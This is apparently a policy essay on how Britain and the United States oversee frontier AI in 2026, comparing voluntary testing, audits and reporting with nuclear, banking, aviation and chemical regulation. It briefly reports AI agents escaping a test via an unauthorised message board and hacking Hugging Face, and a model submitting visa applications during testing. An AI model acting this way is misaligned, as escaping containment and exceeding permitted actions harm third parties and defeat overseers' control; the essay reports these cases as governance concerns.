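Members of Parliament also had trouble finding out what AISI was doing. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), the chair of a Commons committee complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that the committee had waited almost two months for a response to its July request for a meeting. AISI then proposed a date in the parliamentary recess, when members would be away. The committee wanted evidence for an inquiry into AI and the workforce, so AISI was not concealing a test result. But AISI keeps much of its work secret, for good reasons, so legislators need to be able to question it in private or in public, and AISI made that harder.

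Three days earlier, the chair of another committee, Dame Chi Onwurah, had written to the AI minister about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who chairs ARIA, a public body that funds ambitious research. Clifford had accepted a global lobbying role with Anthropic and intended to keep both positions. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to the arrangement.

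Clifford did not run AISI, and the letter contains no allegation that he misused information. But the case shows officials and companies drawing on the same small group of experts. The public learned about it from an announcement. A committee chair then had to ask what safeguards existed, even though the Lords committee had already called for more openness about such conflicts.

### The agent escapes and the Super Intelligence Force

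In her letter, Onwurah also asked about an accident. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay inside a test communicated through an unauthorised message board, escaped the test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had set out to misuse the agents, but the incident changed the political debate about misuse because it involved real break-ins and raised doubts about how well the companies controlled their own tests. Onwurah asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

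President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 a month before the OpenAI incident, so the escapes cannot explain the order or its framework. They more plausibly explain the four-point accord on independent audits and internal controls that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House at the end of September (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The president called the accord "morally binding", which in practice meant that no court could enforce it. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

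In October, the administration created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three vice chairs. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. It did commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models.

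The task force's first action also followed an accident. An Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate corrective action. Emil Michael, a vice chair and defence official, is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

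That system could also help with deliberate misuse. An official who receives jailbreak reports from several companies can see whether the same method works on all their models. But the warning implies that at least one company had been slow to report. Companies have little reason to disclose an embarrassing failure while it is happening.

On 3 December, the White House published dates for the accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies agreed that by 31 December they would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

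The companies will therefore have to choose their auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due. An auditor can start by finding out what controls exist, but can't judge whether a company meets standards that don't exist yet. The companies also pick and presumably pay their auditors, so an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. An auditor without access to classified information also couldn't help with questions about nuclear weapons.

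Scott Kupor, another vice chair, believes that securities law can make audits and direct reports to company boards as powerful as traditional oversight. If an auditor tells a board about a serious danger and the company tells investors that all is well, the investors may be able to sue, which gives directors a reason to take the audit seriously. But securities law protects shareholders, and a company could fully inform its shareholders of a risk to the public and still decide to take it.

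The task force could also give the industry a larger role in regulating itself. Clayton may allow industry leaders to set up a body to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Anthropic also circulated a draft bill to lawmakers, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill would make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

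Lobbying amounts to regulatory capture only if it succeeds, and the companies have not always gotten what they wanted. The administration let them choose their auditors, but it had also suspended one of Anthropic's models. Curi describes a divided government, in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the president's chief of staff encouraged some oversight, while Michael and the president's adviser David Sacks worried that regulation would slow development or reduce competition. Michael is now responsible for building the reporting system.

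### Whether a release needs permission

Officially, an American developer needs no approval to release a model. But *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a bill before Congress that would require a licence for advanced models would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

There is some evidence that developers in the United States do not cooperate entirely by choice. The government has suspended at least one model, and developers know it could do so again. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations, it announced that it was coordinating with the US government to give more partners access "as quickly as possible". This suggests that the company was not entirely free to choose its customers.

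Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models went on sale on 22 September. Two days later, Politico reported that US officials still wanted to review them before foreign partners received them. The companies may have released the models before the reviews were finished, or officials may have completed the essential tests and told them to go ahead.

Officials probably have an informal veto over the few models with the strongest cyber skills, and much less control over the rest. Ropes & Gray had said in June that a voluntary scheme might become mandatory in practice, since companies that stayed out could face informal pressure while their competitors took part.

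An informal veto can work faster than a law, and it could prevent a catastrophe if officials used it on the right model. But a licensing law would normally state what a company has to prove, how long officials can take and where the company can appeal. Executive Order 14409 creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. Officials would have more room to delay a release for political reasons, or to favour a competitor, than under a published licensing scheme. So people who oppose licensing because it gives the state too much power should be at least as worried about the current arrangement.

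### Britain looks abroad

The British government responded to these events mainly with diplomacy. In October, Butcher reported that the government was preparing to push for tougher security measures and international regulation. The Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement on human control of AI, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter.

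This is understandable for a country whose access depends on foreign companies and their government. An agreement that included the United States could protect AISI's access better than a domestic law. But international agreements take a long time to negotiate, and Labour first promised binding rules in 2024. More than three years after Sunak announced early access for Britain, AISI still needs companies' consent for that access.

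### Weaknesses in cryptography

At the start of December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the US government the kind of warning that early cooperation is supposed to provide. While testing unreleased models, the companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and they told the government before the public. On 2 December, the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer standards, and Hashim and colleagues reported the alarm two days later. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies confirmed the discoveries but did not name the algorithms or describe their methods.

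The companies said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Defenders therefore had some time to act before criminals could learn to exploit the flaws.

This is the best example so far of cooperation giving the authorities a warning they could use. A developer can replace its own encryption but can't tell military networks to replace theirs. The companies reported the problem although no law required them to. They had found it themselves, so the episode is stronger evidence for having a trusted channel to the government than for official testing. Reporting a flaw in a public standard was also easier for them than reporting one in their own products would have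 been.

The NSA is an awkward recipient for such a warning because it both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones. It urged American operators to act quickly, consistent with its defensive role. But many foreign networks will use the old cryptography for years, and the agency could exploit the weaknesses there. There is no public evidence that it has done so, though such evidence would be unlikely to emerge while the methods stay secret.

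## Evidence from other hazardous industries

Language models are too new for anyone to know which safety arrangements work over decades. Governments and companies have shared safety work for much longer in nuclear power, banking, aviation and chemicals. American reactors and airlines became much safer under such arrangements, although other changes helped too. Nobody measured whether the programme for chemical plants made them safer. In aviation, shared responsibility for certifying aircraft did not prevent two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people.

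### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that they fund to inspect their plants. Membership is voluntary, but every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026).

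INPO's inspectors visit each plant, rate it and report confidentially to the company. According to slides from CSIS, a Washington research institute, INPO takes the problem to the company's board if managers don't respond, and its pressure can lead to new executives or even a shutdown. A poor rating can also raise the plant's insurance premium.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a public regulator, licenses the plants and can close them. Its chair, Ho Nieh, called INPO's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh was also defending plans to reduce the NRC's own inspections, so he had a reason to praise the industry's. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO criticised the managers for years with little effect. The managers made major changes only after the NRC learned that operators were sleeping on duty and shut the plant in 1987.

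The utilities also had a financial reason to watch each other. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute, up to about $158 million per reactor. Jack Devanney, who writes in favour of nuclear power, argues that this made the plants one another's insurers. He adds that a plant outside INPO would be nearly impossible to insure.

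According to CSIS, a typical plant produced 63 per cent of its maximum possible output in the 1980s and 91 per cent about 30 years after INPO's founding. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from seven a year per plant to none. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so avoiding seven a year would save a plant about $70 million. Much of this safety work therefore paid for itself. AI developers have less to gain from stronger safeguards, which can block paying customers' harmless requests.

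It is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. In *Hostages of Each Other*, a book about the industry after Three Mile Island, Rees considers its self-regulation a surprising success. But price-regulated utilities later sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power companies. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared reactors that were sold with those that weren't, and found that safety improved after the sales. Earth Track, which studies energy subsidies, calls the idea that shared losses lead to self-policing "far from proven", because American reactors have had several near misses since 1979. In 2002, for example, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick.

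The United States has had no meltdown since Three Mile Island, a record of about 4,500 reactor-years (roughly 100 reactors over 46 years). At 95% confidence, this rules out only meltdown rates above about one in 1,500 reactor-years, or one every 16 years for 95 reactors, so even this long record can't prove that the risk is tiny.

AI most resembles nuclear power in its small number of companies and their shared reputation. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered whether the oil industry could copy INPO. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes the commission's conclusion that an industry's reputation, and perhaps its survival, can "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members". The commission thought copying INPO would be difficult, partly because nuclear power had only 26 owners and 66 sites. Frontier AI has even fewer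 developers, and a mass killing with one company's model could lead to a crackdown on all of them.

But most utilities had regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so they lost little by telling each other how to run a plant better. AI developers compete for the same customers. INPO has also had trouble recruiting new kinds of companies. Only one of nine companies in a federal programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's supplier scheme by April 2026, though others were considering it. A former NRC official told Camacho that newcomers who haven't seen the benefits tend to regard INPO as red tape. An AI inspectorate might also struggle to recruit start-ups and foreign developers.

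### Controlled attacks on banks

British financial regulators have organised attacks on banks since 2014. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* explains how the scheme, CBEST, works:

1. The regulators usually choose which firm to test. A few of its senior staff manage the test, and nobody else at the firm knows about it.
2. The firm hires two outside companies that the Bank has accredited. One studies who might attack the firm and how, and the other carries out those attacks.
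3. The testers attack the systems the firm uses every day, not a copy. The firm's managers can pause the test if it might cause damage.
4. The testers rate how well the firm detected and handled the attack. The firm can't change these ratings before the regulators see them.
5. The firm writes a plan to fix the weaknesses, and the regulators check its progress, often for six to 12 months or longer.

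The firm pays the testers, which might tempt them to be lenient, but the Bank's accreditation and the direct ratings reduce that risk. Regulators also press firms to change testers between assessments. If an attack stalls, the firm can help the testers past the obstacle so they have time to examine what is behind it. OpenAI and Anthropic gave government testers similar advantages in 2025.

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* reports 469 successful attack tactics in 13 assessments, an average of 36 per assessment. Many of the weaknesses were basic, such as staff keeping passwords in spreadsheets and some helpdesks hardly checking who was calling. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* notes that these gaps persist even in some of the world's most heavily regulated institutions.

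The tests clearly find faults, but the Bank doesn't estimate how many real attacks they have prevented. It is also unclear whether banks have become harder to break into, because attackers have improved too and the regulators choose different firms each time. CBEST is better evidence that officials can organise realistic tests and make sure someone fixes the faults.

CBEST resembles AISI's work more closely than anything in the nuclear industry, because both involve experts imitating attackers. But AISI could not check OpenAI's final safeguards for GPT-5.5 before the model's release, whereas a bank's regulators would have followed up on the repairs. Banks also have a stronger reason than AI developers to fix their weaknesses, because criminals who break in steal from them or their customers.

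A CBEST test of a bank takes nine to 12 months on average, including about 14 weeks for the simulated attack. AI testers could save time by reusing tests from one model to the next, but they could hardly fit an equally thorough programme into the 30 days that US officials may get with a covered frontier model.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided hitting the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

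The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could punish them, so in 1976 the space agency NASA began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes the names before sharing the reports. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

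NASA has received more than two million confidential reports. This number doesn't measure how safe flying is, because it can rise when people make more mistakes or when they become more willing to admit them. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint body of government and industry, estimated that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. Airlines were also installing better warning equipment in those years, so confidential reporting can explain only part of the drop.

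Reports also do little good if nobody acts on them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The authorities already had evidence of the danger but had not removed it. Investigators examined data from roughly the previous three years, some of it from voluntary reports, and found 15,214 occasions when helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near the airport.

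An AI company that discovers a universal jailbreak is in much the same position as United in 1974. Mehta warns that a jailbreak found at one company may work on similar systems elsewhere before any company can respond through its internal review. So far, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force have mostly warned companies against reporting such problems late, whereas pilots report to NASA because reporting promptly and honestly protects them.

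NASA's method of removing names from reports would be harder to apply to AI companies. Thousands of pilots fly the same aircraft, so removing a name usually hides who made the mistake. There are only a few frontier developers, so a technical description of the problem might be enough to identify the company. Pilots also have a personal reason to report problems, because they may die in an accident that a report could prevent. A developer's staff rarely face that danger.

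### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The FAA lets some Boeing employees approve parts of the company's aircraft on the government's behalf. It has used such arrangements for decades because manufacturers know their products better than the agency does, and it has too few specialists to check every component. American airlines had an excellent safety record under this system, so delegation does not inevitably lead to disaster.

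The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down by moving part of the tail. It relied on a single sensor at a time. During development, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could move that part of the tail about four times as far as the original safety assessment had assumed. Some of the FAA officials responsible for certification did not fully understand the change. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

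In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading activated flight-control software on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. That December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the 737 MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later, after many other countries had done so.

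Manufacturers' employees who approve aircraft on the government's behalf still depend on the manufacturer for pay and promotion. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, which congressional investigators later published, 39 per cent of respondents reported perceiving potential undue pressure. In 2020, Congress passed a law that gave the FAA more control over who does this work and set penalties for managers who interfere with it.

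Neither liability nor legal powers can make up for a poor understanding of the product. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, far more than a second sensor or better training would have. The prospect of such losses did not make the company careful enough, perhaps because its managers didn't expect them. The FAA could have grounded the aircraft after the first crash, but its officials misjudged how urgent the danger was.

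Like Boeing, AI developers do most of their own safety testing, but the FAA had more control over Boeing than any government has over AI developers. Late changes are a danger in both industries, so the public learns little from an official test unless officials check the version that people will use.

### Chemical plants and the terrorist watchlist

The American programme for chemical plants, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, is the closest parallel to catastrophic misuse, because its purpose was to stop people from deliberately using a company's products to kill. The Department of Homeland Security began enforcing it in 2007. According to *Chemical Security*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, officials identified high-risk plants mainly by the quantity and concentration of dangerous chemicals they held. By 2023, officials had classed about 3,200 of the country's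 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk.

Each of these plants had to write a security plan that met 18 standards on matters such as fences, access and computer security. The standards set goals, and each plant could choose how to meet them. Inspectors checked the results and could order corrections. The plants also had to check their workers for terrorist ties, which they couldn't do alone because the government keeps its terrorist watchlist secret. Officials checked about 500,000 people against the list and found 13 matches.

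The checks cost about $500,000 a year for roughly eight years, or about $4 million in total. That is around $8 per person checked and $300,000 per watchlist match. Someone on a watchlist isn't necessarily planning an attack, so these figures can't show how many attacks the programme prevented, if any. But if an attack on a plant could kill thousands of people, preventing even one would be worth far more than the checks cost.

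Congress had to renew the programme's legal authority periodically. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) reports that the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but a motion to consider the bill in the Senate failed. The authority expired on 28 July 2023, and the programme ended.

Murray (2023), the official in charge of chemical security, described the consequences in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty*. Before the lapse, inspectors visited about 160 plants a month and found security gaps in more than a third of them. Officials also checked about 9,000 new names a month against a watchlist. At that rate, they would have checked about 360,000 more people by December 2026 and, if matches had stayed as frequent, found about nine on the list.

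Plants could still ask for free advice through a voluntary scheme, which Murray called "in no way a replacement". The government then cut its staff. GAO reports that the number of people working on chemical security fell from 214 to 52 in a year, and officials stopped most of the scheme's visits to plants. Companies said they no longer knew whom to call. GAO recommended finding a way for plants to have workers checked voluntarily, but the department rejected the idea.

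In a 2024 survey described in the American Chemistry Council's *National Chemical Security Program Vital to Combating Terrorism*, 96 per cent of the trade association's responding members supported restoring the compulsory programme, and more than half said they had no adequate alternative for vetting workers. Companies that had already paid for better security may have wanted their competitors to do the same. But they also valued a service that only the government could provide, much as Anthropic needed nuclear officials to help it recognise dangerous questions.

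It is unclear whether the programme made anyone safer. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) found that the department had completed 3,553 inspections without measuring how much they reduced plants' vulnerability. By 2026, officials still had not assessed the effects of the programme's end, and the old data were no longer in a form auditors could use. Attacks on chemical plants are so rare that a few years without one are weak evidence of whether the programme was necessary. A government that wants to know whether AI testing works would have to measure its effects from the start.

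### What worked elsewhere and what AI has

The nuclear, banking and airline industries each combined several safeguards against the conflicts of interest that arise when companies help police themselves. AI has some of these safeguards, mostly in a weaker form.

| Condition | Example | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A credible sanction in reserve | The NRC can close a reactor | Partial: the US has suspended a model using export controls, but Britain has no clear power to do so |
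| Shared liability for an accident | Reactor owners contribute to each other's losses | Absent |
| Testers the firm does not control | Bank testers' ratings go to regulators without the firm's approval | Partial: government testers are independent but mostly need the companies' consent |
| Protection for honest reports | NASA removes pilots' names, and the FAA usually waives penalties | Weak: the US is still building its warning system |
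| Supervised repairs | Regulators follow a bank's repairs for months | Rare: testers sometimes check fixes, but cannot insist on it |
| A lasting legal basis | The chemical programme ended without one | Weak: American and British testing relies mainly on agreements and executive action |

The most important thing the AI industry lacks is probably shared liability. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations could rely on companies to press a careless competitor because they might have to pay for its accident. An AI company may worry that a rival's disaster will lead to stricter rules for everyone, but it could also gain the rival's customers.

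Nuclear operators and banks have a much clearer idea of what their regulators can demand than AI developers do under the US government's informal veto. European law is more explicit. Mehta notes that the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents, though it largely excludes systems that companies build only for internal use.

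Legal protections, like regulations, can be temporary. American companies' liability protections for sharing information about cyber threats were due to expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress acted (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Banks, utilities and other industries wanted them extended to 2035. If companies can't rely on such protection, their lawyers may advise them to share less.

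### Few cases and slower products

Five cases can't establish which of six conditions matter most. The successful arrangements had several of the conditions at once, and nobody compared an industry that had independent testers with an otherwise identical one that did not. Hindsight also makes it easy to treat every feature of a successful industry's regulation as a cause of its success.

Other cases might reflect less well on voluntary cooperation. In the late 1980s, American chemical companies began a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care, which at first had no real penalties for members that fell short. In 2000, the economists Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that its members were reducing their pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside it. That supports the view that sanctions matter, but pollution is a routine harm that researchers can measure every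 year, unlike a terrorist attack.

The older industries also had time to learn from experience. A reactor may run for decades with much the same design, so a lesson from one plant stays useful at another. Leading language models change every few months, so Mehta proposes adjusting AI safeguards over weeks or a few quarters, rather than over the multi-year cycles that banking regulators use.

A regulator who finds a fault in an aircraft can also ground every aircraft of that type until the manufacturer has repaired it, but cannot withdraw every copy of an open-weight model from use.

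## Institutional options short of a new agency

Instead of setting up a new agency to check models before their release, a government could use its existing testers, security services, industry regulators and courts, or leave more of the work to private auditors or insurers. These arrangements differ mainly in whether anyone outside the developer examines the model and whether anyone can make the developer act on the results.

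| Arrangement | Access to models | Power over a release | Secrecy | Cost | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing body working by agreement | Deep, if the developer consents | None | Most findings stay private | Up to about $100 million a year | A developer withholds a model or doesn't wait for a retest |
| Testing body with statutory powers | Deep, by right | Can demand repairs or a delay | Most findings stay private, but legislators can require reports | The same, plus legal staff and appeals | A foreign developer launches elsewhere first |
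| Benchmarking by security agencies | Brief and voluntary in the US | None on paper | Tests and thresholds are classified | Mostly existing staff and laboratories | Nobody outside notices a mistake |
| Sector regulators | Usually none before release | Only over firms in their sector | Mostly public | Extra specialists in many bodies | Nobody is responsible for the model itself |
| Disclosure and incident reporting | Documents only | Fines for breaking the reporting rules | Public, with redactions | A small office | Developers report late or say little |
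| Approved private auditors | Deep, by law or contract | Can refer a danger to officials | Redacted reports | Developers pay | Auditors go easy on their clients |
| Liability with compulsory insurance | Whatever the insurer demands | Higher premiums or refusal of cover | Private unless someone sues | Premiums | Cover is far smaller than the possible loss |
| Industry body with antitrust protection | Shared reports, seldom models | Pressure from other members | Confidential to members | Membership fees | The riskiest developers don't join |
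| Procurement conditions | Deep for models offered to government | Government can refuse to buy | Contract terms may be secret | Low | The developer sells the model to everyone else |
| Defences downstream of the model | None needed | None | Mostly public | Spread over many companies | Attackers find a supplier that doesn't check |

Several of these options would work only together, such as auditors who can find a danger and officials with the power to act on it.

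### Putting a testing body into law

In the House of Lords on 16 July 2026, a peer pointed out that AISI has no power to compel companies to engage with it, and asked when Britain would regulate AI. The minister replied that the government would legislate where it saw a need, but preferred "context-specific regulation" (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). At an event in Parliament that September, speakers called for licences for advanced AI and a statutory footing for AISI (Figueiredo, *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*, 2026).

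A law could set out AISI's purpose and funding without giving it any power over companies. A minister then couldn't close or redirect the institute without going back to Parliament. A stronger law would let AISI demand a model before release, examine it without its safeguards, check the developer's fixes and delay the release until they worked. The power to check fixes would probably be the most useful, because companies have mostly given AISI access without being required to, but AISI could not verify OpenAI's final safeguards for GPT-5.5.

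American proposals have mostly been of the weaker kind. Congress has never formally authorised CAISI. FedScoop reports that a draft bill from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have done so and provided $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. CAISI would have evaluated AI systems and written voluntary standards. Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell have a similar bill. An amendment from the House Science Committee (2026) would require the commerce secretary to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within 60 days of enactment.

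A testing body that cost $100 million a year would need to remove only 1 per cent of the risk to break even in the earlier example of a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of a $10 trillion loss. If the chance were 0.001 per cent, it would have to remove all of the risk.

Compulsory powers might also make companies less generous to AISI, because it could then punish them. OpenAI and Anthropic gave government testers internal documents and turned off some defences to help them. American pilots were more willing to admit mistakes to NASA than to the regulator that could suspend them. Parliament could follow that model by leaving the testing to AISI and letting a minister decide whether to delay a release. A company would still know that the minister would see the findings, but it could discuss a problem it only partly understood with testers who were there to investigate it.

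### Security agencies and independent assessors

Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA decides which models count as covered frontier models. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, objects that the NSA therefore both sets the standard and judges who meets it. The group's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside the agency has the access and expertise to catch its errors.

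Its remedy is to bring in federally funded research and development centres, non-profit laboratories that work for the government under long-term agreements. Candidates include MITRE, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the agencies involved. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. They would assess the models, and cleared officials would still make the final decision. The government already uses outside assessors in this way when it approves cloud computing services.

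These laboratories would be more independent of developers than of the NSA, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already pays many of them. A laboratory that often contradicted the NSA might worry about its next contract. The government could reduce this pressure by letting assessors report disagreements privately to congressional committees.

An extra assessor takes time, and officials may have only 30 days with a model before trusted partners receive it. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the added time and expense are manageable because the laboratories are already under contract. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, which would make it harder for officials to reward a favoured company with early access.

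The order's threshold covers only cyber skills, so independent assessors would not by themselves fill the gap in biology. But the same kind of institution could fill it, since Los Alamos, a federally funded research and development centre, ran one of the laboratory uplift trials.

### Existing regulators and government buyers

The British government prefers context-specific rules, which leaves most AI oversight to industry regulators. They know their industries well and often have strong powers over them. A regulator can make a bank test its defences or a utility replace vulnerable equipment, whether the threat comes from a person or a model.

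In the July debate, a peer warned that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add considerably to these regulators' work and asked whether they had the skills and resources. The minister said the regulators would be able to recover more of their costs through fees and could get technical advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. Another peer thought that regulating AI sector by sector would leave gaps in accountability.

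Catastrophic misuse falls into one of those gaps. Sector regulators oversee things like medicines, banks and water companies, so none has an obvious reason to examine a general-purpose model before its release, even one that can help someone make a pathogen. Nor do they regulate the terrorist who uses it. They are therefore better placed to protect the likely targets of an attack than to supervise the model.

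Governments also have some influence as customers. Without a new law, they can write contracts that require developers to submit a model for testing before the government buys it. OpenAI has proposed a federal framework that includes this requirement, along with third-party audits and tests for severe risks. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that these requirements rely on evaluation methods that don't exist yet. Until they do, governments that require a test will have trouble defining a passing result.

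The money at stake is modest too. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which a company with many billions in revenue could afford to lose. Contracts also let officials punish a company over an unrelated issue, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed. A published list of conditions that applied to every bidder would make that harder.

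### Duties to disclose and report

American states moved faster than Congress. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares laws in California, New York and Illinois, which all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also report certain incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator, rather than a separate AI agency, to oversee frontier developers.

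These laws mainly make companies keep their own promises, so they do little to constrain a developer whose framework promises little. Still, an employee, journalist or state lawyer can compare a published promise with what the company does, which is harder with a private agreement. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in carrying out the law to influence AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

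A larger weakness of SB 53 as a means of preventing misuse is that it defines a reportable incident mostly by harm that has already happened, or by theft or loss of control that hurts someone. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in an ordinary test doesn't have to report it as an incident.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced on 25 June 2026, would fill this gap by making the Commerce Department the central recipient of reports about dangerous capabilities as well as security breaches and accidents. Developers would have seven days after discovering a problem to report it, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The department would then have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases. The department would set the reporting thresholds in consultation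 with developers and other experts, which might make the rules workable but would also give the companies a chance to weaken them.

In September, senators proposed that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, enforce disclosure rules for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). The FTC has long experience of catching companies that mislead the public but much less of judging whether a laboratory protocol is dangerous, so it would be better at enforcing honest disclosure than at interpreting what companies disclose.

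### Licensed auditors

Private auditors could examine many models without the government having to hire all the specialists. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, would have the Commerce Department license "independent verification organisations" to do this. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the largest developers would have to retain one for continuous assessment. The auditor could see unredacted records at any time, and could subcontract specialised parts of the work while remaining responsible for them.

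Licensing would let officials exclude incompetent auditors, but a developer could still choose the most agreeable licensed one. The bill would have Congress's audit office report every year on whether the auditors were independent of the AI industry. Officials could provide a stronger safeguard by assigning the auditors, or at least by making developers change them regularly, as British regulators encourage banks to do with their testers.

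There may also be too few auditors to license. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants binding federal standards, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no independent private market for checking frontier models exists yet, so the government must do the work first and hand it over gradually, if at all. This order seems safer, because private auditors could learn from methods that AISI and CAISI had already tried. But the government would still need some testers of its own to check the auditors' work.

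Another problem is that auditors under the FRONTIER Act would have to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. That requires estimating how likely a catastrophe is, and two competent auditors could disagree on that by a factor of 100. A standard based on whether a novice can get past the filters in a given number of hours would at least give them something to measure.

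### Insurers and competitors

Compulsory insurance is meant to help with the judgment-proof problem, where a company can't pay for all the harm it causes. The insurer would owe what the company couldn't pay, so it would have a reason to check the company's safeguards. If careful companies paid lower premiums, companies would have a financial reason to be careful.

The effect of an insurance requirement on safety spending depends on the amount of cover. Suppose a law required $20 billion of cover and an insurer put the yearly chance of a full claim at 0.1 per cent. Before expenses and profit, the premium would be $20 million a year. Halving the risk would save the developer $10 million a year, enough to pay for some tests but not for a $1 billion safety programme. For the premium to reflect the whole of a $10 trillion loss, an insurer would have to promise more than ten times the capital of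 the world's reinsurance industry.

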